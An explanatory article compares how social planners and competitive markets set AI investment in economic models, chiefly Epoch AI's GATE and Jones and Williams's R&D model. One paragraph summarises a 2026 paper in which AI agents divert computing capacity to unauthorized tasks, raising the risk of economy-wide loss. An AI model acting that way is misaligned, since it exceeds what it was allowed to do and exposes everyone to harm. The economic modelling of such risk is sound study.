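# Social-planner and competitive-market investment in economic models of AI

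## What a social planner and a market each decide

Economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how spending on chips, data centers and research produces more capable systems, and how those systems then change output, wages and growth. Economists use them to estimate how large the AI build-out could become and when AI might do most of the work that people do now. Every model needs a rule for how much output the economy invests in AI. In some models, the choice is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximize the welfare of a representative household or of society. In others, firms and households make the choice, each pursuing its own interests.

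Who decides how much to invest in AI can matter as much to a model's results as the technology it assumes. Two models with the same chips, returns to research and tasks for AI to learn can have different AI spending if a planner decides in one and competing firms decide in the other. Because spending buys the computing power and research that make AI better, the date of advanced AI can differ too. Someone who sees only the two dates could easily mistake this for a disagreement about technology.

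### The planner's problem

The standard planner comes from a growth model that David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans each published in 1965. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model*, one of a series of online economics lectures, describes an economy without prices or budget constraints, in which a dictator tells people what to produce, what to invest and who consumes what. The dictator is a benevolent one. Each year t the economy produces output Y, and the planner splits it between consumption C and investment I so as to solve

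max Σ βᵗ u(Cₜ)  subject to  Cₜ + Iₜ ≤ Yₜ

The function u gives the household's utility from consumption, with each extra unit of consumption adding less than the one before, and β is a number a little below 1 that makes later utility count for less. Investment builds capital, which raises later output, so the planner trades consumption now against consumption later. The planner invests until the last unit adds as much discounted future utility as the household gives up by not consuming it today. With β at 0.95 and consumption steady from year to year, a unit of investment has to return at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, units a year later.

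*GATE*, a simulation model of AI automation from the research organization Epoch AI (2025), keeps this problem and adds more kinds of investment. Its planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. Epoch AI says it uses a planner to avoid potentially arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. A planner's problem only has to specify technology and preferences, while a market model also has to specify the number of firms, how they set prices and how far they can keep their discoveries to themselves.

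### Competitive equilibrium

In a market nobody chooses the total. A competitive (decentralized) equilibrium is the outcome when each firm and household chooses for itself and no one gains by changing their choice alone. Moll (2024), in *A Simple Macro Model, Equilibrium & Welfare Theorems*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, gives the textbook version. Households maximize utility at the going prices, firms maximize profit at the going prices, and demand equals supply for every good and every input. In the notation used above:

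households: max Σ βᵗ u(cₜ) within their budgets;  firms: max F(kₜ, nₜ) − wₜnₜ − rₜkₜ;  demand = supply

F is the output a firm gets from capital k and labor n, w is the wage, and r is the price of renting a unit of capital. In this version, no one is large enough to affect prices. This doesn't describe the leading AI companies well, since they are few and large, so models of AI races mostly use a wider notion in which each firm also takes its rivals' choices as given. The definition in words covers both cases.

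### When the two coincide

QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Competitive Equilibrium* replaces the planner in the 1965 model with competitive markets. Technology and preferences stay the same, but households own the capital and rent it to firms, and both take prices as given. The lecture uses the planner's solution to work out the corresponding prices, then verifies that no household or firm would want to choose differently at those prices.

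A firm rents capital until the extra output from one more unit equals the rental price. A household that saves one more unit therefore earns all the extra output that unit produces. Because the household faces the same return as the planner and is equally patient, it saves the same amount.

This is a case of the first welfare theorem, which states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. Pareto efficient means that no feasible change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Moll lists four conditions: firms and individuals take prices as given, they are rational, they have perfect information, and there are no externalities, which are effects of a decision on others that the decider does not take into account.

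Efficiency in this sense is a weak requirement, since an economy in which one person consumes everything may meet it. Modelers avoid this problem by assuming a representative household. If all households are identical and receive the same amount, they have no conflict over distribution, and the efficient allocation is the one the planner would choose.

Economists also use the result as a shortcut. The planner's problem is often much easier to solve, so they solve it and treat the answer as the market outcome. Moll warns that this works only if the theorem's conditions hold and the problem also satisfies convexity, which rules out increasing returns to scale. A planner's path for AI investment can therefore serve as an ideal or as a forecast, but using it as a forecast requires more assumptions. For *GATE*, Epoch AI considers the planner's path a possibly reasonable forecast if the key markets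 turn out to be competitive, but it expects a "significant gap" if firms capture only a fraction of the benefits of their research.

### Where AI departs from the theorem

Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls technology a nonrival and partially excludable good, meaning that any number of people can use it at once and its owner can keep only some of them out. Two labs can use the same training method at once, for example, though they cannot both run the same chip at full capacity. Price-taking competition cannot survive in an economy with such technology. Suppose a lab spends $10 million to find a better training method and anyone can then copy it for free. Competition among the copiers drives the method's price to zero, so the lab never recovers its $10 million. A lab that foresees this will not make the investment.

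*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) explains the link to increasing returns. Twice the workers and machines, using the same ideas, can already make twice the output, so an economy that also doubles its stock of ideas should more than double its output. Private research then seems to require some market power, because nobody could pay for it without a margin over cost. *New ideas about new ideas*, a VoxEU article on Romer's Nobel Prize, pairs those profits with a second departure from the theorem, known as knowledge spillovers. Later inventors benefit from the insights of earlier ones, who are hard to compensate for this help.

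AI sellers' market power varies across the industry. An OECD policy brief describes the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, as dynamic over the past three years, and points to a greater risk of entrenched incumbents in concentrated segments such as hardware and data. The effect of market power on investment is ambiguous, because a seller that charges well above cost serves fewer customers than a planner would, but its margin also rewards the next innovation.

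The third departure is harm to outsiders. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, software that acts with some autonomy. The agents may divert part of that capacity to unauthorized tasks, which raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each investor takes account of its own exposure to the loss but treats the probability as fixed. This is sensible for one small firm, but the investors' combined choices change the probability.

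The conditions on rationality and information also look doubtful for a technology whose payoff nobody knows. But the market's choice can differ from the planner's even when those conditions hold. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), every firm knows exactly how replacing workers reduces the spending that all firms depend on. If firms in such a model still automate too much, their incentives are the cause.

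### Two projects

A firm compares the cost of a project with what it can collect, while a social planner compares that cost with the gains to everyone. Two hypothetical projects show how much their decisions can differ.

If a project costs 100 and is worth 300 to society, the planner builds it for a net gain of 200. A firm that can keep 40 percent of the value collects 120, so it also builds the project, for a profit of 20. A firm that can keep only 20 percent collects 60 and would lose 40, so it does not build, and society misses the gain of 200. An innovation's appropriability is the share of its total value that its maker can collect. The rest goes to customers who would have paid more than the price, to rivals who copy the innovation, and to later researchers.

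The firm that captures 40 percent of the social value makes the right choice here, even though 180 goes to others. Low appropriability changes decisions only for projects whose social value is below a cutoff. At 40 percent, a project that costs 100 must be worth at least 250 to society for the firm to recover its cost, so the firm turns down projects worth between 100 and 250. At 20 percent, the cutoff is 500.

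The second project costs 100 and is worth only 50 to society, but it brings the firm 150 because it takes a rival's customers. If the firm captures all 50 of the new value, the other 100 is profit that the rival used to earn. The firm builds the project because it gains 50 after costs, even though the rival loses 100 and society is 50 worse off. Profit that an innovator gains by taking a rival's customers, with no gain to society, is called business stealing.

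Both forces can affect the same project. Suppose the firm that keeps 20 percent of the first project's value also takes 60 in profit from a competitor. It now collects 120 and goes ahead, which is the right outcome, even though the added 60 is not a gain to society. Evidence that AI companies capture little of the value they create therefore doesn't establish that they invest too little, nor does evidence that they take one another's customers establish that they invest too much. Whether they invest too little or too much depends on the net wedge, the gap between the private and the social return to one more unit of investment. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Jones and Williams, 1999) combines both forces with spillovers and duplicated research in one growth model, and solves it for both a market and a planner.

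### Three meanings of "optimal"

Papers on AI investment use "optimal" and "efficient" for quite different standards. The broadest is that of the welfare planner in the Cass-Koopmans model, which both *GATE* and Jones and Williams use. This planner maximizes the discounted sum of utility from consumption per person, and counts in full both the gains to customers and the help that today's research gives to later research.

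The joint-profit benchmark is a narrower standard. It is the choice that maximizes the combined profit of the firms in an industry, leaving out consumers and bystanders. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their version the cooperative optimum. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing AI labs with a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and notes that this rule differs from a social optimum.

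The two standards can disagree about the first project. Suppose the industry as a whole can keep only 20 percent of the project's value. Building it then lowers joint profit by 40, so the joint-profit benchmark rejects it even though the welfare planner wants it. The second project fails both tests. Finding that firms invest more than is good for their industry therefore doesn't establish that they invest more than is good for everyone.

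Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also define an intermediate case, a planner who maximizes μ times workers' income plus (1 − μ) times profits. When μ is zero, this is the joint-profit benchmark, and a higher μ puts more weight on workers' income.

A planner may also count the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the first project raises the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost society 250,000. The expected loss is 250. Adding the building cost of 100 brings the total to 350, which exceeds the project's value of 300, so this planner does not build. A firm that keeps 40 percent of the value and treats the disaster's probability as given still builds. Pinter uses such a planner, who considers human welfare and recognizes that total AI capacity affects the risk.

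Gan's benchmark is easy to confuse with Pinter's because both include a catastrophe. In Gan's model the catastrophe destroys every lab's stake in the future, and the common rule includes that loss but not losses to everyone else. A planner who included those losses would presumably accept more delay for safety, although one who also included consumers' gains from earlier AI would have a reason to accept less.

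### Four things that can be too low or too high

The term "AI investment" is just as imprecise. Its broadest meaning is total AI spending, most of which is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) compares this kind of spending with a socially efficient level in a model where firms compete for a few dominant positions. Pinter's AI capacity is a closely related quantity.

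Research is only one kind of investment. Jones and Williams measure research spending as a share of the economy's output, but they study research in general, and their work predates the current AI boom by decades. A single figure for "AI investment" would hide the fact that an economy could build too many data centers and still do too little research. This could happen because rivals can copy an algorithm but have to pay for their own buildings.

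AI development can speed up or slow down without any change in total spending. In Gan's model, the supply of computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, and each lab divides its share among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A lab speeds up by moving chips from serving customers to capability research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) has a similar structure, in which firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. In either model, "overinvestment" would mean a bad division of resources, which data on capital spending alone would not show.

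Firms automate jobs with AI that already exists. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to move from workers to AI. It saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI on each task it moves, and pays integration costs that rise as it automates harder tasks. This does not improve the AI itself, so firms in the model could automate far too many jobs without bringing the next generation of AI any closer, except to the extent that their payments for AI services fund its development.

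## GATE: a planner that would spend trillions on AI at once

Under the default settings of GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, the welfare-maximizing social planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025 alone. This total includes computing hardware and research on hardware and software. Epoch AI's launch post calls an immediate outlay on this scale unrealistic. The planner's spending could differ from real-world spending because private companies have different incentives, or because the model's assumptions about the technology are mistaken.

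### From chips to output

In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which both raise effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks that people are paid to do. This raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the increase in chips and research.

Epoch AI measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), a chip's basic arithmetic steps. *GATE* starts from about 10¹⁸ of them per year for each dollar of hardware, a figure based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Hardware research raises the number of operations that a dollar buys, but only for chips that factories have yet to make. Software research helps every chip already running. Both kinds of research follow the same rule, which for software efficiency S and yearly research spending I is

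growth rate of S = θ S^(−φ) I^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace. A positive φ slows progress as S rises, since researchers find the easy improvements first. When the exponent λ is below 1, each further dollar of research spending adds less than the one before. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. It multiplies an estimate of 0.4 for research labor, which comes from work on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35 because money buys research labor imperfectly. This evidence is thin, and the model's treatment of private incentives depends heavily on it.

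Chips get expensive when the planner wants many of them quickly, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to expand. Under the default settings, this friction multiplies the cost of adding chips by about 1.3 when the planner adds 10 percent of the existing stock per year, and by ten when it adds 100 percent. The stock also loses about 30 percent of its capacity each year to failures and obsolescence. A planner that still wants to spend trillions in the first year must expect a very large payoff.

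The payoff comes from automation. Epoch AI assumes that AI can do about 10 percent of all tasks at the start, and that a training run of roughly 10^36.5 effective FLOP would let it do all of them. The largest run at the model's start used about 5 × 10²⁵, almost eleven tenfold increases short of that level. The share of automatable tasks stays flat at first, then climbs steadily over about the last six tenfold increases. Letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem can replace up to two and a half of these increases. The 10^36.5 figure comes from an older forecast that drew on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

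Effective compute that isn't used for training is used to run the finished models. Epoch AI converts it into "digital workers" by dividing the compute assigned to a task by the compute needed to match one person at that task. On an automated task, a digital worker can completely replace a human one. But the tasks are complements, so those that only people can do limit how much automating the others raises output. Under the default settings, if AI supplied unlimited labor for a third of all tasks and nothing else in the economy changed, output would rise by only 50%. Output rises further once people move to the remaining tasks and the economy builds more capital.

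### What the planner maximizes

The planner looks for the path that maximizes

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β is a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and n is population growth. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At twice today's consumption, a further dollar is worth only about 37 percent as much as a dollar now. This gives the planner a reason to hold back, because heavy investment takes from people today for the benefit of people who will be much richer.

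Besides dividing up output, the planner splits compute each year between training models and running them, and assigns people to tasks. A computer search improves a plan covering many decades until it finds no better one. In the default version, the planner knows the whole technology in advance, including how much compute full automation takes, so it will buy chips years before they bring any return.

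Using a planner lets Epoch AI avoid assumptions about market structure and makes the problem easier to solve. *GATE* acknowledges the drawback that the model yields no prices, wages or interest rates, which researchers could otherwise have compared with real ones.

### The $25 trillion figure

At launch, the default planner immediately assigned 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho 2025), published three months later by two people who worked on the model, put the optimal figure for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI puts the world's gross saving at about 27 percent of output, so AI investment would nearly equal it. Part of the money would come out of investment in ordinary capital.

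In the same default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive" and consider it extremely unlikely. They were surprised by how little automation such growth requires in the model. Growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does 30 percent of tasks. Passing 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

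GATE's explanation for the huge investment starts with wages. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all work would capture much of that income, so an enormous upfront cost might pay off if it brought full automation sooner. This argument needs adjusting for a social planner, because income that moves from workers to the owners of chips is no gain to society. The planner counts only the additional output that digital workers produce.

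By a rough calculation, spending $25 trillion now is justified only if output grows far beyond today's wage bill. If the spending bought one extra year of a $50 trillion gain, ten years from now, the gain would be worth about $31 trillion today, discounted at 5 percent a year. But if consumption per person has doubled by then, the planner values the gain at only 37 percent of that, or about $11 trillion, and would not spend the $25 trillion. In GATE, output does grow enough, because adding chips can expand the digital workforce much faster than the human workforce grows.

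The model starts with the world spending about $200 billion a year on AI hardware and roughly $105 billion on hardware and software research, together about 0.3 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho read the gap between this spending and the planner's as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that its size puzzles them. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will become cheap, or follow one another. They also acknowledge that investors may see a flaw in the model.

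The last possibility deserves considerable weight. Epoch AI says in a guide to the online version that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and aren't its own forecasts. It trusts the broad patterns more than the numbers, and it warns that some odd results may occur because the software failed to find the best plan.

### The R&D wedge

Epoch AI offers an optional setting, the "R&D wedge" (ξ), which makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect the fact that firms cannot capture all the benefits of their research. Its default value is 8, and users can choose anything from 2 to 20.

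The planner acts as though each research budget I were only I/ξ. Putting this into the research rule gives

perceived growth = θ S^(−φ) (I/ξ)^λ = ξ^(−λ) × θ S^(−φ) I^λ

How much the planner invests depends on what one more dollar adds, which is the derivative with respect to I:

perceived marginal return = ξ^(−λ) × λ θ S^(−φ) I^(λ−1)

Everything after the multiplication sign is the true marginal return, so the wedge scales that return by ξ^(−λ).

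With ξ = 10 and λ = 0.14, the factor is 10^(−0.14), or about 0.72. If another billion dollars of research would actually add one percentage point to the yearly growth of software efficiency, the planner believes it would add 0.72 of a point. The planner therefore counts almost three-quarters of the value of research, even though a wedge of 10 sounds as if developers captured only a tenth of it.

This is because returns diminish steeply. Ten times the money buys only 1.4 times the progress, so a planner who believes that nine-tenths of the budget is lost still expects most of the progress. Even at the maximum ξ of 20, the planner counts 66 percent of the marginal return. ξ would have to be about 14 million for the planner to count only a tenth of it, as a developer who collects a tenth would. A wedge of 10 would reduce the counted return to one-tenth only if λ were 1.

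The wedge equations printed in *GATE* don't match this derivation. For software, the paper gives the marginal return as

λ θ S^(−φ) (I/ξ)^(λ−1)

This expression seems to omit a factor of 1/ξ, which the chain rule requires because an extra dollar of I adds only 1/ξ of a dollar to I/ξ. Without that factor, it equals the true marginal return times ξ^(1−λ), so with ξ = 10 the planner would overvalue research by a factor of about 7.2. Epoch AI's online documentation has the same formula. But Epoch always describes the wedge as lowering research investment, so this is most likely a notation error that isn't in the simulations.

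The paper's appendix, however, describes a planner who underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ, which would be a far stronger wedge. The table compares the three versions at ξ = 10. Its last column shows how much research the planner would choose if the value of faster progress were held fixed.

| Version of the wedge | Perceived marginal return (true return = 1) | Research spending |
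|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by ξ | 0.72 | falls by 31% |
| Return divided by ξ | 0.10 | falls by 93% |
| Formula as printed | 7.2 | rises tenfold |

According to the documentation, a wedge of 5 cuts research investment "by 1/5th". At that value, dividing spending by ξ cuts it by about 23 percent, which roughly matches. But the phrase may loosely mean "to a fifth", which would be closer to the stronger version.

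Whichever version the simulations use, the planner never learns that it underestimated research. Epoch AI first computes the plan that would be best if research were as weak as the planner believes. It then simulates the economy under that plan with research at its true strength, so efficiency grows faster than the planner expected. Epoch AI considered letting the planner revise its plan each year but decided against it because the computation would take much longer.

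A company that can't collect the full value of its research may know exactly how much its discoveries will help everyone else, but leave that benefit out of its calculations. Such a company would anticipate the faster progress and adjust its chip purchases, whereas GATE's planner buys chips expecting slower progress than actually occurs.

The documentation and the paper are also inconsistent about how the wedge affects research. Epoch AI notes in the documentation that the wedge lowers the social return to research too, so research delivers less. Under the paper's two-step procedure, research should remain fully effective. The difference matters for estimating a delay with the wedge, because less effective research would slow AI down even if companies invested exactly as much as the planner.

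### Why the total barely moves

When Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10, the planner's initial investment barely changed. They infer that uncaptured benefits probably don't fully explain why actual spending is so far below the planner's. Adding uncertainty on top of the wedge had a larger effect. When they gave the planner a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can eventually do all of them, initial AI investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

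This may be because the wedge applies to research but not to chips. The owner of a chip can rent it out and keep the income, so even a planner who undervalues research would still buy chips. The result with uncertainty fits this explanation, since doubts about automation lower the expected payoff from chips too.

How well the explanation works depends on how the planner's AI budget is split between chips and research, which the reported totals don't show. If research made up a tenth of the budget, a 31 percent cut in research would lower the total from 24 percent of world output to a little over 23. If it made up half, the total would fall to about 20 percent, which is hard to call barely a change. So either research is a small part of the budget or the planner buys extra chips to make up for slower research.

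Another possible explanation is that the wedge is mild. If the simulations divide spending by ξ, the planner still counts 72 percent of the return on extra research, so there is little reason to expect a large response. The test would then be weak evidence about a market in which labs keep only a tenth of the value they create. If the simulations instead divide the return by ξ, the test is much tougher and supports Potlogea and Ho's inference more strongly.

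The claim that owners keep the returns on chips is also only partly true. They plausibly do for chips that serve paying customers, but chips also train models. *GATE* likens training to research, because a developer can copy a trained model to any number of machines without training it again. If rivals can copy or imitate the model too, its developer loses part of the return on the chips that trained it. The wedge does not include this loss.

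Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, found that GATE also lacks a separate category for the compute that labs use for research experiments. He believes labs use more compute for these experiments than for training or for useful work. If he is right, much of what companies spend on chips is research spending, and a wedge that covered it could lower the planner's total noticeably more.

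Even so, a fall from 24 percent of world output to 15 percent is a reduction by a factor of only 1.6. Getting from 15 percent to the 0.3 percent at the model's starting point would take a further reduction by a factor of about 50.

### What one number leaves out

The wedge changes only how the planner values research. In a real AI market, a developer's revenue from a new model depends on how soon rivals offer something similar and how far they then cut prices. Both can change from year to year, but ξ is constant. It is also the same for hardware and software, although a training method may be much easier to copy than a chip design.

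Market power affects the use of AI as well as research, since companies with high margins would use fewer digital workers than a planner would. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model may overstate how fast the digital workforce grows because it leaves this out. A higher ξ doesn't correct for it, because the planner still uses every available chip.

Racing is even harder to represent. When companies compete for a dominant position, the private return to research can exceed the social return, which would require a ξ below 1. *GATE* says users could explore overinvestment with the wedge, but the permitted range of 2 to 20 allows only underinvestment. A lower ξ also wouldn't capture duplicated work. Five competing labs may each have to train a nearly identical model, which a planner would have no reason to do.

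The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this problem in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell would divide the model's training figures by five to account for five leading labs, though compute is growing so fast that this might delay automation by only about a year. Fradkin guesses that companies' inability to capture the gains from research outweighs the pressure to race, which would mean too little investment overall. Neither offers an estimate, and GATE can't provide one.

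### Reviews and replies

The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, argues that sufficiently complete markets would reach the planner's solution, apart from the externalities of research. Such markets would include a way for inventors to charge everyone who benefits from their ideas. This reading of the model is helpful, but the exception is large. Training has a high fixed cost and its product can be copied, so the problem Romer identified with price-taking competition extends well beyond the two research budgets that the wedge covers.

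Golub mainly asks for more wedges. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest early to secure a later monopoly, which works like a subsidy to research. Taxes and actual subsidies would also be easy to add, and Golub expects they could shift timelines a great deal because investment builds on itself. Golub also questions whether the world underinvests in AI research at all. Companies ignore some of the harm that AI could do, including political instability and loss of control over weapons, and a planner who counted such harm might want slower development. Potlogea and Ho partly agree, saying that AI's negative externalities have to be weighed against their case for more investment.

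Benzell and Fradkin find the results harder to accept. Before reading the paper, both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading it barely changed their estimates. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings that the online version allows and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. Benzell thinks a useful planning tool should at least be able to produce a scenario without a takeoff.

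Benzell also objects to how the model determines saving, which directly affects the $25 trillion figure. In GATE, one far-sighted household decides how much the whole world saves. Real saving depends on government deficits and on who receives the income, and full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell had advised one of the developers to let users set the saving rate. Users could then keep GATE's model of technology but replace the planner's high investment rate with a more typical one.

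Greenblatt thinks the model is too cautious. Its assumptions effectively ignore AI that does research faster or better than people can, which Greenblatt considers a fatal flaw. Even its 95th-percentile scenario is much slower than Greenblatt's median case.

Potlogea and Ho answer that criticism from both sides is a reason for moderate confidence, and that people who are nearly certain either way about explosive growth are probably overconfident. They are wary of adding obstacles until the model produces a result that looks sensible. With the research wedge, uncertainty and a ban on workers changing tasks all included, they still get 12 percent growth once AI does 40 percent of tasks. That is a fair reply to critics who say a particular bottleneck would prevent fast growth, but it doesn't answer the complaint about market structure, since all of these versions still have a planner. *GATE*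 lists a version with markets first among its directions for future work.

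## Jones and Williams: why a market can do too little research or too much

The research and development (R&D) wedge in *GATE* is a single number that can only make the planner do less research. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, by Jones and Williams, separates four gaps between private and social incentives, two of which lower private research and two of which raise it. The model dates from 1999, and Jones and Williams published it in a journal in 2000. It covers R&D in the whole economy and compares the share of output that the market spends on research with the share that a welfare planner would choose.

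### Four distortions in one economy

Firms in the model make a final good from labor and many kinds of capital goods. Research produces designs for new capital goods. The owner of a design is the only seller of that capital good and charges more than it costs to make. Anyone can start a research firm, so new ones enter until the profits they expect just cover their costs.

Inventors collect only part of what their designs are worth to buyers (incomplete appropriability), which lowers research. Knowledge spillovers usually lower it too, because inventors also collect only part of what their designs are worth to later researchers. But spillovers can raise research if researchers find the easy improvements first, because each discovery then makes the next one harder and the inventor ignores that effect.

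Duplication leads firms to do too much research. Jones and Williams give the example of two researchers who discover the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing of each other. In a patent race, firms duplicate work knowingly. Each small firm expects every dollar it spends on research to achieve the same amount. But when all firms spend more, they repeat more of one another's work, so each dollar achieves less for everyone.

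Business stealing also makes investment in research too high. Suppose a company invents a computer that controls a car engine. The computer works only with redesigned engine parts, which otherwise do the same job as the old ones. The inventor earns a profit on both the computer and the new parts, although only the computer adds anything. The profit on the parts previously went to the makers of the old ones.

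The inventor also knows that someone will eventually replace its own design, which lowers the design's value and discourages research. But the inventor takes its rivals' profits before it loses its own, and the earlier gain is worth more than the later loss as long as the interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate. Under that condition, business stealing raises research on balance.

### The two formulas

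Research spending R adds to the stock of designs A according to

(1 + ψ) × new designs per year = δ R^λ A^φ

where δ sets the overall pace and ψ is the number of existing goods replaced for each truly new one. If λ is 1, there is no duplication. If λ is 0.5, doubling all research raises its output by only 41 percent. A positive φ means that earlier designs help new research. (In *GATE*'s research rule, a positive φ means that progress gets harder.)

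From this rule Jones and Williams derive the share of output, s, that goes to research once the economy is growing steadily:

market: s = [(η − 1)/η] (1 − α)(1 + ψ) g_A / [r − g_Y + (1 + ψ) g_A]

planner: s = λ σ g_A / [r − (g_Y − g_A) − φ g_A]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| η | price divided by the cost of making one more unit | 1.29 |
| α | labor's share of output | 0.64 |
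| ψ | existing goods replaced per truly new good | 1.65 |
| g_A | yearly growth in the number of designs | 6.1% |
| g_Y | yearly growth in output | 3.3% |
| r | real interest rate | 7% |
| σ | percent rise in output from 1 percent more designs | 0.196 |
| λ | strength of returns to total research spending | 0.25 to 1 |
| φ | help from earlier designs | 0.86 to 0.46 |

In both formulas, the numerator is a yearly flow of gains from new designs, and the denominator is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts that flow. The market formula counts profits through the term [(η − 1)/η](1 − α), the share of output that design owners earn as profit, which is about 8.2 percent in the main example. The planner's formula replaces this term with σ, which is 19.6 percent. Inventors thus collect about 42 percent of what their designs add, a shortfall known as the appropriability problem.

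Business stealing enters through ψ, which appears only in the market formula. It adds the profits from replaced goods to the numerator and the risk of being replaced next to the denominator. Duplication enters through λ, which appears only in the planner's formula because no private firm takes duplication into account. The spillover term φg_A also appears only in the planner's formula, where it lowers the discount rate, so later gains count for more.

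### What the numbers give

Jones and Williams set most of the values from US data for the second half of the twentieth century. The 7 percent interest rate is the stock market's average real return over a century. Estimates of how long a design stays profitable ranged from about four to 25 years, and Jones and Williams chose ten. In the main example, sellers charge about 29 percent over cost. They would charge 54 percent if buyers didn't have the option of refusing the new technology and buying the old goods at cost.

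With these values, the market spends 6.6 percent of output on research, whatever λ is. The optimal share is 6.5 percent if λ is 0.25 (0.99 times the market's share), 11.1 percent if it is 0.5 (1.67 times), 14.4 percent if it is 0.75 (2.17 times) and 17 percent if there is no duplication (2.55 times). The market's share is nearly optimal at the lowest λ only because large errors happen to cancel.

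Jones and Williams also remove the distortions one at a time. If inventors could collect the whole gain from their designs, the market's research share would rise by 140 percent. If they counted how their work helps later researchers, it would rise by 16 to 36 percent, depending on λ. Removing business stealing would lower the share by 24 percent, and removing duplication would lower it by 100(1 − λ) percent, or 50 percent when λ is 0.5. Inventors' failure to collect the whole gain, the appropriability problem, is therefore the largest force for too little research. Among the forces for too much, duplication outweighs business stealing unless λ is above about three-quarters.

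The result also depends on the interest rate. A high rate lowers the value of helping later researchers, so the planner cuts research by more than the market does. At 14 percent, twice the stock market's average return, and with λ at 0.5, both formulas give a research share of about 5 percent. Jones and Williams find overinvestment only when the interest rate is very high and duplication is extremely strong.

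The market's R&D share in the example looks too high. US industry spent an average of 2.2 percent of private output on R&D between 1957 and 1997, only a third of the model's figure. Jones and Williams think official figures miss a good deal of research, which would explain part of the difference. But if the official figure is right, the real shortfall is much larger than the ratios above imply, since an optimal share of 11.1 percent would be five times the recorded one.

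### If designs lasted one year

New AI models replace old ones much more often than once a decade, so business stealing could be a much stronger force in AI than in the main example. Jones and Williams did not calculate such a case, so the figures that follow come from putting new values into their formulas.

If a design lasts one year instead of ten and the markup stays at 29 percent, the market's research share rises only from 6.6 percent to about 7.9 percent. The planner's share stays the same because it does not depend on who earns the profits.

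| λ | Optimal share | Optimal ÷ market, ten-year designs | Optimal ÷ market, one-year designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 11.1% | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 14.4% | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| 1.00 | 17.0% | 2.55 | 2.15 |

The rise is small because design owners as a group still earn only 8.2 percent of output, however often firms take profits from one another. Research firms will not spend more than they expect to win, so the share of output the market spends on research can't exceed 8.2 percent. Business stealing therefore can't turn underinvestment into overinvestment here unless duplication is already heavy. With heavy duplication (λ at 0.25), the market does about 20 percent too much research.

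Holding the markup fixed is a generous assumption. In the full model, faster replacement also lowers the markup, because more of each innovation consists of goods that buyers could get in an older version at cost. With one-year designs, the highest possible markup falls from 29 percent to about 3 percent, and the market's research share falls to about 1.1 percent, which is a tenth of the optimum when λ is 0.5. So fast replacement can lead to slightly more research or far less, depending on whether sellers can keep their prices up. Market data are needed to determine how much value AI companies actually keep.

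### How much research is duplicated

Jones and Williams work out a rough lower bound of 0.5 for λ from studies of how research raises productivity. They mention one estimate of about 0.2, from patent data, but doubt that it applies to their model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how much technological progress a fast-growing population of AI researchers could bring, uses 0.75.

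*GATE* uses lower values of λ, 0.4 for research labor and 0.14 for research spending. In the Jones and Williams formulas, with ten-year designs, the optimal research share is 1.4 times the market's if λ is 0.4 and 0.6 times if λ is 0.14. The market would therefore do too little research at the first value and too much at the second.

The higher value of λ is probably the better one for this purpose. If extra money buys less than proportionally more research labor partly because labs bid up one another's salaries, the extra pay is income for researchers and not a loss to society. Jones and Williams also assume that research firms are very small. When a large AI lab doubles its research, its own teams start to overlap, and the lab will take that part of the crowding into account. Both points make overinvestment less likely than a low λ suggests.

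*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes duplicated work in a run where four AI agents developed a program for reading XML files and shared their notes. Two of them started from the same version, independently chose the same next feature, and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, with the same score. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, and one recorded it in the shared notes, but another overlap still followed.

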